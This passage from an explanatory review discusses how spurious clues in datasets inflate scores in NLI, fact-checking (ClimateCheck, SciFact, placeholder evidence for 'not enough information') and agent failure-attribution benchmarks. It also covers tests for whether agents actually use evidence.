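A score of 26.7 per cent, far below guessing, is consistent with a misleading clue. Cleaning significantly improved five of the nine classifiers, but Llama's remained below chance. On another 131 pairs written without regard to surface features, cleaning made no significant difference to any classifier. The reversed pairs are an extreme case because the researchers inverted the same features they had cleaned for, but the random subset shows that the gain didn't come from having fewer examples.

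### Fact-checking

In fact-checking, the claim corresponds to the hypothesis and the evidence to the premise. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine systems on four datasets in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* On ClimateCheck, a set of social-media claims about climate, the most accurate system was Longformer, which was given only the claim and scored 61.8 per cent. It beat the top two systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, both of which search for evidence.

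The team takes this as a sign that the claims contain clues, but the retrieved evidence was also poor. The competition's runner-up, SANCTUARY, found only 12 per cent of the relevant documents in its top five results on ClimateCheck. On SciFact, where it found 65 per cent, it scored 70.2 per cent, while the fine-tuned claim-only models stayed below 47. Supplying the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across models. Label balance also matters, since accuracy and an average over the labels can differ by up to 20 points for the same system.

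The evidence can also contain clues to the label. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* examines the label "not enough information". For this label, a dataset's makers have to supply evidence that doesn't settle the claim. They can insert a placeholder, pick an unrelated passage, or find a passage on the right topic that doesn't settle it. The researchers built several versions of SciFact that differ only in this choice.

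DeBERTa trained with placeholders learned to recognise a placeholder, scoring 1.000 for this label on placeholder tests and 0.000 on related but insufficient passages. The result was the same across all five seeds and for RoBERTa and SciBERT. Training on a balanced mixture of all the constructions raised the share of difficult cases the model caught to 91.5 per cent, though this test has only 54 examples.

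The language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.793 on the difficult passages with a prompt alone and 0.054 after fine-tuning on placeholders. The prompted score somewhat overstates its ability, because the model answered "not enough information" for 45 per cent of the examples when only 34.5 per cent had that label. Balanced fine-tuning lowered the share of these answers to 34.3 per cent and raised the score to 0.817. The drop after placeholder fine-tuning therefore came from the data, which fits the NLI evidence that models learn most of these clues from the dataset itself.

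A benchmark can also fail to expose a shortcut if it has no examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *When Verification Fails* (2026) reports that false claims in existing benchmarks can be rejected after checking only their most conspicuous part. On those claims, a model that checks only that part gets the same score as one that checks every part.

### Agents and their evidence

*Auditing Failure Attribution* found a similar problem in benchmarks that ask a model to locate the mistake in an AI agent's run. In one group of 311 runs, the benchmark's builders had inserted an error into each run, and the agent's written reasoning stopped at that step in all but one. Choosing the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7 per cent of the time. Models fine-tuned on these runs scored at least 99.7 per cent, against 58.8 per cent for a prompted GPT-4.1. When the auditing team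 added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points and the prompted models lost at most 9.

In the same audit, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one step at a time were each right on 82 of 163 failures in another benchmark, but only 36 of those were the same. The classifier did better on errors that researchers had inserted (65.7 per cent against 48.1) and much worse on natural ones (20.0 against 54.5). They tied only because of the benchmark's mix of inserted and natural errors. An NLI model and a hypothesis-only model could differ in the same way, so similar scores need a closer look.

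*Identity or Evidence?* (2026) describes a fuller series of checks for agents that answer life-science questions. The agent may know the answer from the name of a gene or drug, so one version of the test replaces names with meaningless codes. Other versions delete the evidence or replace it with evidence from a different question.

The last check adds a decisive line of evidence that is right 95 per cent of the time. An agent that uses evidence at all should improve sharply. If the tested agent doesn't, the test can't show whether it ignores only weak evidence or all evidence. The NLI tests could use the same control. Before concluding from a swapped premise that a model ignores premises, a researcher could add a sentence that settles whether the hypothesis is true and check that the answer changes.
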